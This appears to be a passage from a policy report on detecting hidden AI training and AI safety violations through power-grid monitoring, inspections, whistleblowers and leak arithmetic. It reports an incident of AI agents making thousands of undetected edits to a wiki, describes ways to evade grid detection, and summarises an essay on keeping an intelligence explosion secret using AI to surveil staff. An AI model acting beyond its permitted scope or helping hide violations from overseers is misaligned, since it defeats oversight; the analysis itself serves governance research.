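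Parshall tested this by adding the recorded power use of AI jobs to real measurements from the electricity network at the California Institute of Technology. Power lines usually have three live wires. When the simulated site drew from only one, it unbalanced the line, and the detector found the pulse in every hour of almost every test. When the site drew evenly from all three, the detector usually couldn't distinguish the pulse from the power use of other equipment, so an operator could avoid detection by wiring a site this way.

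When a site switches on, its power draw jumps, and spreading the load does not hide that jump on the supply to a single building. The detector caught at least 98% of the jumps there, however the site was wired. On the main supply to the campus network, which carries about 20 times as much power, it detected sites with evenly spread loads no more often than it raised false alarms.

### Millions of false alarms

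Parshall set the pulse detector to raise about one false alarm a day on each line. The United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, so a national system would raise about 6 million false alarms a month. Reducing that to one a month would require a false alarm rate about 6 million times lower.

Even the target of one false alarm a day was hard to meet. The detector came close in the typical test, but in a few tests it raised 6 to 13 times as many false alarms as intended. Ordinary electricity use had changed between the week when Parshall set the alarm threshold and the weeks of the test.

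Combining signals could help. A real training site should have a high load factor, a jump in power use when it starts and a steady pulse afterwards, and few innocent customers would have all three. But nobody has measured the error rate of this combination on a real utility's network.

### How many inspections it would take

The hardest sites to find are those behind the meter of a larger customer, such as a factory. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice a site that adds less than 20% to its host's use, so inspectors have to choose hosts at random. Suppose there are N possible hosts, S of them conceal a site, and inspectors visit k different hosts. The chance that they miss every site is about

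(1 − k/N)^S.

Parshall aims for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The next table gives the number of hidden sites a training run would need and the number of inspections per year.

| Size of hidden run | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 sites; 24,112 inspections | 2 sites; 8,239 inspections | 1 site; 329 inspections |
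| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 sites; 2,649 inspections | 18 sites; 1,627 inspections | 1 site; 329 inspections |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 sites; 267 inspections | 174 sites; 181 inspections | 12 sites; 77 inspections |

The 10²⁵ run in 16-chip sites is the hardest to find. It needs 13 sites, and about 235,000 American businesses are large enough to hide one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 13, inspectors must visit about 21% of those businesses. That comes to 48,000 visits over two years, or 24,000 a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency makes each year.

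Splitting the 10²⁷ run across 2,048-chip sites takes 12 sites, almost the same number, so inspectors must again visit about a fifth of the possible hosts. But each site draws 3.3 MW, and only about 700 businesses use enough electricity to hide that. Inspectors therefore need about 150 visits, or 77 a year. The difference between 24,000 and 77 comes almost entirely from the number of possible hosts.

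Larger runs are easier to find even if the sites stay small. With 16-chip sites, a run ten times as large needs ten times as many sites, and inspectors only have to find one. The number of inspections needed therefore falls by about 90% with each step down the first column.

A single building housing the developer's largest run would need about 20,000 chips and 32 MW of power. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that load, and they are heavily documented places such as refineries and steel mills.

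The table's figures rest on the favourable assumptions that inspectors know how large the hidden sites are and that every visit to the right host succeeds. If inspectors don't know the sizes, detecting a 10²⁵ run takes about 40,000 inspections a year, and detecting a 10²⁷ run takes about 800. Visits to the right host could also fail, because an operator could disguise the chips as ordinary servers or switch them off before the inspector arrives. If only half of these visits succeed, runs spread over many sites require roughly twice as many inspections.

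Power companies would also miss some sites that add more than 20% to a customer's use. Parshall tested a simple screen that flags a lasting 20% rise in monthly consumption. It missed 17% to 26% of these sites, which roughly doubles the number of inspections again. Together, the two problems raise the number of inspections from 24,000 to nearly 100,000 a year in the hardest case, and from 77 to about 300 in the easiest.

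Finding one site may not stop the run, because an operator who loses one of 131 sites still has 130 unless the first leads investigators to the rest. The discovery may also come late. If inspections proceed at a steady pace, the chance of finding at least one of the 13 sites by the end of the first year is about 76%, so roughly one such run in four would reach its halfway point undetected.

Becker's comparison of gain and penalty applies here too, except that Parshall assumes a violator who gets caught also loses the gain. Even with a 95% chance of being caught, cheating is then worthwhile if the gain is more than 19 times the penalty. A government that thinks a secret model would give it a decisive military advantage might take that risk. Parshall's method also relies on trustworthy meters, and such a government would control its own power companies.

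### Hidden loads that power companies have found

Power companies already search for hidden electricity use of about this size, mostly by cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners. The best-documented case is in British Columbia, where growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, according to the utility BC Hydro. Parshall estimates from police records that 3,000 to 4,800 sites were stealing this electricity, and that the lights at each used about as much power as a 16-chip training site.

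BC Hydro used a form of material accounting to detect electricity theft. It measured the electricity entering each local line, then subtracted customers' metered use and expected losses. Any large remainder suggested theft, which field investigators then looked for. By December 2015, the company had 9,116 measuring points on its network, and it said its smart-meter programme had cut theft by more than 80%.

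The line-by-line comparison explains only part of the fall in electricity theft. It began in 2015, but theft had been falling since 2012, when BC Hydro was still relying on smart meters and other analysis. The figures are BC Hydro's own, and an opposition politician disputed them at the time. Before smart meters, BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year, which Parshall estimates was about a tenth of the sites where electricity was being stolen.

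Other power companies looked for unusual customers:

- Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of homes with high consumption. Court filings say it lowered the threshold from 7,000 to 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month between 2014 and 2023. A 16-chip training site would use about 19,000.
- Chelan County in Washington State had found 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines by the time it stopped accepting new applications in March 2018, and had shut down 19 of them. Its methods included watching for sustained jumps in use.
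- In Dagestan, in southern Russia, engineers cut off the internet in two villages without warning. Electricity use immediately fell by 3.2 MW, which they took as evidence of about 900 mining machines.

The Dagestan test is relevant to AI because sites that share a training run also need to communicate. An operator could defeat the test by keeping the chips working while communication is interrupted.

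These cases may make hidden AI sites look easier to find than they would be. Most of the growers and miners were stealing electricity or paying a household rate for commercial use, so the utility was losing money and had a reason to look. A training site that pays its bills would leave no gap in BC Hydro's calculation, because its use counts as both electricity supplied and electricity sold. The utility would also have no motive to report a paying customer unless a regulator asked.

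Data also often has to be combined with other information. Britain's energy regulator counted how five suppliers got their leads on electricity theft in 2013. Data analysis provided 8%, meter readers 26%, and tip-offs, the police and other sources 24%. A hidden training network would create potential witnesses too. Parshall estimates that 130 small sites would keep at least one or two technicians busy full-time, and electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might also notice the equipment.

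### Violations that need no hidden hardware

The leading developers could break the rules discussed in this report without hiding any chips. A company with 100,000 H100s in a declared data centre could pass California's 10²⁶-operation threshold in about 15 days. If it misreported the training run, it would break the rules even though every chip was accounted for and its electricity bill was as expected.

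The EU and California currently rely on developers' own reports to apply their FLOP thresholds, according to *FLOP around and find out*. The paper tests ways for outsiders to estimate FLOP counts independently, so far only on a single machine with two older chips.

Electricity use could provide a rough check. Wasil and colleagues explain that an inspector who knows how much energy a data centre used can estimate how many operations its chips performed. Suppose a developer reports a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the data centre used enough electricity for 10²⁶. Total electricity use would be the same whether the developer understated the run or used the other half of the computing for failed experiments or answering customers' questions.

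Parshall cites research by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who found that the rhythm of a data centre's power use distinguishes training from answering questions. An inspector with detailed power measurements could use this to catch a company that trains a model in a data centre it has declared for customer service. But the rhythm would not identify the model or show whether the company had tested it for dangerous abilities.

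Many breaches of a safety framework need no additional computing. For example, a developer can leave its internal AI agents unmonitored, fail to report an incident or publish a false summary. Skipping a promised test saves a little electricity, but far too little to notice among the developer's other computing.

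## Which insiders report violations, and how often their reports expose them

Skipping a safety test barely changes electricity use, but the engineer who should have run the test knows it was skipped. The engineer's manager and the colleague who wrote the system card may know too. Contractors, suppliers and former staff can also be insiders. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it.

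### What each insider could prove

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, gets a bad result, and reports in its system card that the model passed. Suppose it also hides an incident that the law requires it to report. Several people would have evidence of these violations, but the evidence would differ from person to person.

| Insider | Evidence of the suppressed test | Evidence of the unreported incident | What this person may not know |
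|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who ran the test or handled the incident | Raw results, their dates and the message that passed them on | Alerts, logs and notes made at the time | Whether another team repeated the test, or whether the company told the regulator |
| Manager who changed the report | Earlier drafts and the reason for the change | Messages about the decision not to report | The technical detail |
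| Contractor hired to attack the model and find its weaknesses | The model's dangerous answers and the contractor's own report | Instructions to fix or investigate something | What the company did with the work |
| Cloud supplier | The size and time of a computing job | Unusual network traffic or complaints from victims | What the job was for |
| Departed employee | Memories of the result and of who discussed it | Memories of the incident | Anything that happened after leaving |

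The engineer can best show what happened, but the manager has the best evidence that the company meant to hide it. Evidence of intent matters in California because a developer there can defend a false statement as reasonable and made in good faith. The company could answer the engineer's results by saying that a later test went better, but it would struggle to explain an earlier draft that included the bad result before the manager deleted it.

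A manager who hands over that draft also confesses to their own part in the violation, but some insiders report anyway. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers it studied had been complicit in the wrongdoing.

Contractors can compare their own findings with what the company published. If a contractor got the model to explain how to make a pathogen and the system card includes no such result, the contractor has good reason to be suspicious. But the company may have fixed the problem before the release, and the contractor probably wouldn't have seen the fix.

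A cloud supplier knows little about its customers' safety tests. It would be much more likely to know about an undeclared training run, because it bills customers for computing. Developers that own their data centres have no such supplier to report them.

Former employees no longer risk dismissal, but they usually lose access to the records when they leave. Some companies let them use internal reporting channels. For example, one policy among the answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) covers former employees, contractors, academic partners, and suppliers with access to the company's systems.

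### How many frauds come to light through tips

Advocates of whistleblowing often describe insiders as the best source for detecting violations. *A Public Calling for Private Employees* (Van Loo, 2026) quotes an article by West and Bowman that calls private employees "the single most significant source for detecting and preventing crime", ahead of regulators, police and auditors combined.

The largest body of evidence comes from surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996. In these surveys, tips include reports to a supervisor or company hotline as well as reports to the authorities.

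Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24% of all the frauds (55% of the 43% exposed by tips), or slightly more if some of the anonymous tips came from staff. That is more than internal audits found. Employees also carry out internal audits and management reviews, and including the frauds found that way brings the total to about half.

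Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, write that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries and internal audits uncover 16.5%, citing a 2018 law article by Katyal. The 40% figure may include tips from customers, who are not insiders, because it is close to the share of fraud that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) attributes to tips of every kind.

A bigger problem is that ACFE studies fraud against the employer. About 90% of its cases involved employees who stole or misused the organisation's resources, and only 6% involved false financial statements. An employee who reports a thieving colleague helps the company, and the person who answers the hotline wants to catch the thief. When an AI developer hides a failed safety test, the company benefits, and a hotline report may reach the people responsible. Van Loo observes that American whistleblower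 protections are strongest when a report helps shareholders.

Tips were also slower than some other methods. The typical fraud exposed by a tip had lasted 12 months, compared with 7 months for automated monitoring of transactions and 6 months for surveillance. Organisations with a formal reporting channel caught frauds after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, because organisations that set one up probably have better controls in general.

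### Why a share of detected cases can mislead

ACFE's examiners could only describe frauds that somebody had found. The 43% is the share of those frauds that tips exposed, so it does not measure the chance that a tip will expose a hidden fraud.

The earlier example of the three detection channels shows the difference. The invented annual rates were 0.05 for tests, 0.05 for discrepancies and 0.10 for insider reports. Insiders are then the first to expose

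0.10 ÷ (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 50%

of the violations that surface. If all three rates were ten times lower, insiders would still account for 50%. But the chance that a violation surfaces within five years would fall from 63% to about 10%. A survey of detected cases would look the same in both worlds.

Insiders' share of detected cases also overstates what would be lost without them, because other channels would eventually catch some of the same violations. In the original example, insiders account for half of the detected cases. Without their reports, the five-year chance of detection would fall from 63% to 39%, so the number of detected cases would fall by a little more than a third.

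Insiders can also account for a large share of detected violations because the other channels are weak. If a regulator never inspects anyone, most of the violations it learns about will come from tips, even if very few employees report. AI regulators have barely begun to inspect, so a high share for insiders in the next few years would not prove that staff report readily.

### Cases in which outsiders came first

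Insiders did not raise the first public alarm in the best-known AI incidents of 2026. Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own servers. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, which went undetected until late August. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) relied on outside research and on two people familiar with the matter, who may have been insiders.

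At Volkswagen, too, road tests had raised suspicions more than a year before an employee spoke to the regulators. The employee's report was valuable because the agencies already had measurements that Volkswagen could not explain.

Unlike a suppressed test, all these cases left traces outside the company. For violations that leave no such traces, insiders may be the best source of detection only because the alternatives are so poor.

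### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker's study is the most detailed attempt to draw lessons for AI regulation from past whistleblowers. They chose 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives.

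Many of the results are ranges because some facts were unavailable. The low end of each range is the result if every unknown case is a "no", and the high end is the result if every one is a "yes".

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower was an insider | At least 90% |
| Moral reasons played a part | At least 87% |
| A grudge played a part | At least 33% |
| Money played a part | 27% |
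| First report went to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went to someone outside it | At least 83% |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The whistleblower lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Whistleblowing harmed their career | 43–57% |

The two definite outsiders were Harry Markopolos, who reported Madoff's fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who exposed the energy company Pacific Gas and Electric. About 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Beri and Baker suggest that executives appear often because they have the most access to information. Insiders made up a smaller share of the SEC's whistleblowers, 62% by its own figures.

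Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first told someone in their own organisation. This gave the organisation a chance to correct the problem before any authority heard of it, but it also gave a dishonest organisation time to destroy evidence or isolate the employee. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites an SEC report in which three-quarters of the people who received awards had first raised their concerns internally. A company that ignores an internal report therefore runs a real risk that the next one will go to a regulator. But all the SEC's award recipients eventually reported outside their organisations, as did at least 83% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, so neither figure shows how many employees gave up after the first attempt.

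Most of the wrongdoing was still going on when the whistleblower reported it. In the 19 such cases with a known end, it lasted a median of three years. The mean was about seven years, because two cases ran for 26 and 38 years. At least 67% of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, so their hesitation probably explains only part of the delay. Some of the delay came before they knew about the wrongdoing, and some came after their first report, when nobody acted.

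There is reason to doubt the finding about moral motives, since whistleblowers look better if they claim to have acted on principle. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several people's accounts and looking at what each person stood to gain. They also cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues, in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives although they could earn a share of the money recovered. Even if the 87% is accurate, it describes only people who spoke up. Colleagues with equally strong principles may have stayed silent, in which case we can't judge whether a company is safe by how principled its staff are.

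In at least 43% of the cases, the whistleblower had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and in at least 40%, doubt that anyone would act. In at least 47%, the whistleblower risked losing social standing, for example because colleagues disapproved of whistleblowing.

Beri and Baker acknowledge three limits. They included only people whose reports succeeded, so they cannot tell from the data what separates success from failure, or reporting from silence. They tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who did not report. The cases are also famous, which probably explains why only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. Finally, the sample is small, so even if the lists represented whistleblowers perfectly, a share of 57% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

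The retaliation figure could be too high because journalists like to write about employees who were fired for telling the truth, or too low because employees whom a company silenced early never became famous. Government bodies also account for 43% of the cases and intelligence for 20%, and an intelligence officer faces different pressures from an AI engineer.

Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, while only 47 whistleblowers received an award. A tip can be true without earning an award, so these figures don't measure how many tips were accurate, but they do show how much sorting an authority may have to do before a report exposes a violation.

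### Whether AI staff know and trust the reporting channels

Evidence about staff at AI companies is limited. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, interviewed current and former insiders, including contractors, at the leading developers. It concluded that a large share did not know of or understand their company's reporting system, but it does not say how many people it interviewed.

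AIWI also collected anonymous comments. One person found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels, and thought these more likely than dismissal. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had attended training on internal whistleblowing. These comments show how a channel can fail without anyone openly punishing a report, but they are few and were gathered by a campaigning group, so they can't show how common the problem is.

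*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. The question covered doubts about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated benchmark score would count. It also asked only about meetings, and an employee who avoids contradicting a manager in front of colleagues may still be willing to use a confidential hotline.

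AIWI has designed a better survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns staff could raise, what stops them and which channels they could use. Respondents do not have to name their employer, so AIWI screens out impostors with questions that only someone inside such a company could easily answer. Volunteers may still differ from their colleagues, because people with a grievance have more reason to take part.

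Companies can make it safer for employees to look up the rules on raising concerns by publishing them. OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy in January that protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company policy. Employees can now read it without asking a manager for a copy. Publishing a policy builds awareness more easily than trust, which depends on what happened to the last person who complained.

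### Routine contact between employees and regulators

Van Loo, who teaches at the Wharton School, argues that regulators should not have to wait for a whistleblower. Large American companies employ about as many lawyers, auditors, risk managers and compliance officers as there are police officers patrolling the streets, and regulators rely on these staff to enforce the law from within. He would prefer that regulators rely on "core" employees, the junior and mid-level staff who do the company's main work, such as scientists, computer engineers and sales agents.

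A core employee who sees a profitable violation now has few good choices. Van Loo writes that companies use trade secret law, confidentiality agreements and internal policies to scare staff away from regulators, and that employees who go public often ruin their careers. He proposes more confidential ways for ordinary employees to report problems to regulators, which agencies could create under their existing powers. More ambitiously, he proposes that society see private employees as having a duty to the public as well as to shareholders.

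In AI, an official might talk to a few dozen engineers every quarter and ask which safety tests they ran before the last release. An engineer could then answer a question instead of deciding to accuse an employer. That would help people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. Beri and Baker expect such uncertainty to be common because breaches of AI rules may not be clear-cut. AIWI already offers a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

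Regular conversations would also give some protection to the person who speaks. If officials meet 40 engineers and later ask for the records of a particular test, the company can't easily tell who mentioned it. The protection is much weaker if only two of the 40 knew about the test.

The proposal has several weaknesses. Engineers know the company's most valuable secrets, and an official who hears them could leak them or later take a job with a competitor. Engineers also know only part of what the company does, so an official might spend months investigating a supposedly skipped test that another team had completed. Managers who expect their staff to talk may put less in writing and tell fewer people. Officials could reduce the first two problems by keeping what they hear strictly confidential and comparing several accounts before acting, but they have little influence over what managers write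 down or share.

Officials who interview a developer's staff need to understand the answers. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving reports about AI have technical experts or ready access to them. Officials would also need the authority to conduct interviews, and SB 53 does not provide for routine ones. Van Loo draws on agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Reserve, which already send engineers and examiners to companies.

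Companies may also punish employees for outside contact they consider unauthorised. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, including Tomek Korbak, the critic of its embedded assessments. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The researchers deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026) presents the firings as evidence that companies cannot be left to supervise themselves. Koch runs AIWI and wrote the article with two other advocates, so the account is partisan, and the dispute remains unresolved. Whoever is right, the firings may make other employees more cautious about talking to outsiders.

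Even if staff feel safe, random interviews are less likely to uncover a violation when fewer of them know about it. Suppose officials interview a random tenth of a developer's engineers each quarter. Four engineers know about a suppressed test, and two of them would answer honestly if asked. The chance that officials interview at least one of those two is 19% in a quarter and 57% in a year. If the company had told fewer people and only one honest engineer knew, the chance over a year would fall to 34%.

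## Whether a secret shared by many people can last

The more people know about a violation, the likelier it is that one of them will report it without waiting for an official to ask. Many people conclude that a large violation can't stay hidden for long. Their argument has four premises:

- A large violation needs many participants.
- Each participant has some chance of revealing it.
- These chances add up as the number of participants grows.
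- One revelation is enough to expose the violation.

Each of these can fail, and AI companies give reasons to doubt all four.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose n people know about a violation, and each has the same chance p of revealing it in any one year. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone stays silent for t years is

(1 − p)^(nt).

The table shows the chance that at least one person talks within three years.

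| People who know | p = 0.1% a year | p = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 100 | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Making each person ten times as likely to talk raises the chance of a leak about as much as telling ten times as many people. A large number of participants therefore proves little about whether a secret will last unless we also know how likely each person is to talk.

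### Estimating how often people talk

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated p from three real secrets in order to judge whether popular conspiracy theories are plausible.

| Secret | People counted | Years before exposure | Chance that one person talks in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
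| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, then worked back to the smallest p that would fit. He also deliberately counted far too many people. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. Overcounting lowers the estimated chance that any one person leaks, so the estimate errs towards secrets lasting.

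Even so, very large secrets are unlikely to last. At the lowest of the three rates, a group can have at most 1,257 members to keep its risk of exposure over ten years to 5%. If the moon landings had been faked and all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in under four years.

At the same rate, small groups can keep a secret for a very long time. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

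Grimes's formula for the chance of exposure within t years is slightly different from the one above:

1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^n)).

The two versions agree closely for small groups. For huge groups, Grimes's version understates the risk because it caps expected leaks at one a year. In his version, even a conspiracy of a million careless people would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

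The original paper also contained an error, which a reader using the name nmrqip pointed out three days after publication. When the number of conspirators changed over time, Grimes had multiplied the current leak rate by the total time elapsed. As conspirators died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out began to fall, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the leak rate over time instead. For a single event that needs no continuing cover-up, the original paper had put the chance of exposure above 5% for a group of about 650. In the correction, the chance passes 5% within ten years for a group of about 1,328. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

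A more serious objection is that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so these three may have been unusually likely to leak. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought that his overcounting of participants more than made up for it. The two biases have opposite effects, but there is no way to tell which is larger.

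The estimate depends heavily on who is counted as knowing the secret. Grimes counted 500 forensic staff at the FBI, but only 28 people were dedicated hair analysts, of whom at least 26 had given misleading testimony. Counting 500 people at the FBI, the method implies that a secret known to 100 people has a 7% chance of coming out within three years, while counting 28 raises the chance to 73%. The rate from the PRISM case gives about 0.1%. A regulator can't use estimates this far apart to judge whether a secret at an AI company would last.

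Hagen, citing the philosopher M Dentith, adds that none of the three people who exposed these secrets was really a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst reported fraud at the FBI that he had taken no part in, and Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. Grimes's p therefore reflects how often colleagues discover and report a secret more than how often participants confess, though either could expose a violation that a company wants to hide.

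The same cases show that one revelation may not be enough. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but the scandal did not break until 1998. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals, and others had questioned its ethics before Buxtun succeeded in stopping the study. Suppose 100 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year. If listeners believe only one report in five, the chance of exposure within three years falls from 95% to 45%.

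### Why large firms struggle to cheat on tax

Economists have used the same arithmetic to explain why governments can collect so much tax although audits are rare and fines are low. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites US tax authority figures showing that Americans evade 56% of the tax on personal income when nobody else, or almost nobody else, reports that income to the government, but less than 5% when an employer or bank reports it in detail.

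An employer and its staff could all gain by agreeing to report lower wages to the tax authority. Kleven and colleagues show that they would report no wages at all if everyone could promise never to tell. But a large firm needs accurate records to run its business, and many employees use them. Any of these employees might reveal the true figures because of a quarrel, a moral objection or a mistake.

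Suppose each of N employees has a chance ε of doing so. If the government finds out, the firm and its staff pay the missing tax plus a fine of θ times that tax. Evasion stops being worthwhile once

(1 − ε)^N ≤ θ/(1 + θ).

If the fine equals the missing tax, the right-hand side is one-half. Evasion then stops paying when the firm has 69 employees if ε is 1%, or 693 employees if ε is 0.1%.

Rewarding informants can make evasion collapse in much smaller firms. Suppose the government pays an informant 10% of everything it recovers. An employee then gains by informing unless their wages account for at least 10% of the income the firm is hiding. In a firm with eleven employees, at least one must account for less than that, and so has a reason to inform.

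Random tax audits in Denmark found less evasion in firms with more employees, as the model predicts. But audits miss some evasion, and they would show the same pattern if large firms were better at hiding it.

Under the model, a large firm could still cheat by telling fewer people. Kleven and colleagues observe that most corporate tax evasion takes place through illegal tax shelters that only a few key accountants understand. These shelters save a lot of money relative to the number of people who know about them. Suppressing a safety test is more like using a tax shelter than falsifying a payroll, because it could be worth millions of dollars to the developer and only a few people would have to know.

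However, a developer that hides test results from its engineers slows its own work, because they need the results to improve the model. The engineers may also wonder why the results are hidden.

The tax model works partly because the penalty grows with the amount evaded. California's fine is capped and does not grow with the developer's gain, so the fine alone won't deter a very profitable violation, even if many employees might reveal it.

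### When everyone stays silent together

Multiplying each person's chance of staying silent is correct only if they all decide independently. In a follow-up paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes says that his model depends on this assumption. Colleagues at the same company share an employer, a culture and often legal advice, so their decisions are probably linked.

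Suppose 100 people know about a violation, and each has an average 1% chance of talking in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of exposure within three years is 95%. Now suppose that in half of all companies nobody would ever talk, and in the other half each person has a 2% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance of exposure falls to 50%. Adding more people barely raises that chance, because in half of the companies nobody would talk no matter how many people knew.

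Several things could make a whole group silent:

- **Loyalty.** Staff may believe that their company is safer than its rivals and that a scandal would only help those rivals.
- **Guilt.** Anyone who approved a false system card would have to admit their own part in it.
- **Fear.** One dismissal can frighten a whole department. Ross notes that people who expose a conspiracy they belong to can lose their income and reputation, and may go to prison.
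- **Doubt about the law.** If the company's lawyers tell all 100 people that the safety framework doesn't require a test, most of them may accept it. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex turned on exactly this kind of question.

A secret can also come out faster when insiders' decisions to speak are linked. A round of layoffs or the resignation of a respected scientist can change many people's minds about staying silent in the same week. Once one person has spoken, a colleague who confirms the story takes a smaller risk and makes the first report much easier to believe.

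### Counting the people who understand

The n in the formula is the number of people who know enough to recognise the violation, which can be far smaller than the number who work on the project. A thousand people may help to build a model, while only five know that it failed a biological-weapons test and that the system card says it passed. If each of the five has a 1% chance of talking in a year, the chance of exposure within three years is 14%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 1.5%.

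A company can limit how many people know a secret by dividing the work. For example, one engineer runs the test, another summarizes the results, a manager alters the summary, and a third engineer copies the altered version into the system card. Only the manager knows that the summary was changed. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, who was the link between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, on how planners divided secret operations so that any single leak would reveal little.

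A violation can stay secret even when many people know about it, as it did at Volkswagen, where engineers who knew stayed silent. Dividing knowledge among employees doesn't reliably hide a violation, because the engineer who ran a test may read the published system card and notice that the result has changed.

The number of people who know a secret may also have to grow over time. Ross discusses the philosopher Brian Keeley's claim that small conspiracies have to grow because the conspirators must recruit whoever investigates them, and replies that they can deceive the investigators instead. An AI company faces this choice with its own staff when it receives a formal request for documents. Lawyers and engineers have to prepare the answer, and the company must either tell them the truth or hope that they don't discover it. If the number of people who know rises from 5 to 15, the chance of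 exposure within three years rises from 14% to 36%.

Staff turnover also increases the number of people who know the secret, since employees who leave still know it. Suppose a continuing violation requires five people in the company to know about it, and one of them leaves and is replaced each year. After three years, eight people know. Adding up the risk over time, as Grimes's corrected formula does, gives an 18% chance of exposure, compared with 14% if no one had left. If people who have left are three times as likely to talk, the chance is 25%.

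Former employees may well be more willing to talk. Kleven and colleagues note that laid-off workers have less to lose by reporting tax evasion. They give the example of Japan, where laid-off workers can claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid its contributions, and these claims help officials find the employers who cheated. But an AI researcher who leaves a company may still have reasons to stay quiet, such as holding shares in it or wanting to work with former colleagues again.

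### When AI does the work

AI systems now do much of the programming and research at leading developers, so a project may need fewer people who could become witnesses. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, calls it somewhat unlikely but plausible that a company could keep such an explosion secret.

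A company might want secrecy to keep competitors from racing harder, to avoid a government shutdown or takeover, or to keep foreign governments from stealing the model. In California, hiding the risks could break SB 53's reporting rules on internal use.

The author compares human and AI staff using a hypothetical secret military project in North Korea. To keep human researchers quiet, the project's leaders would have to confine them for years, question them with lie detectors and monitor every conversation. These measures are expensive and make people work badly. An AI system can't leave, and its operators can record everything it reads and writes and easily erase its memory.

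The essay proposes that a company could take these steps:

- It replaces many of its researchers with AI systems, and moves the people to other teams so that a wave of departures doesn't raise suspicion.
- A very small group of scientists directs thousands of AI workers.
- AI systems monitor the company's computers for signs of whistleblowing and identify employees who seem likely to report, so that managers can keep them off sensitive projects.
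- AI assistants give each remaining employee only the information their task requires.

These steps would reduce both the number of people who know and the chance that each one talks. Suppose a company cuts the number from 100 to 10, and monitoring lowers each person's yearly chance of talking from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of exposure within three years then falls from 95% to 14%.

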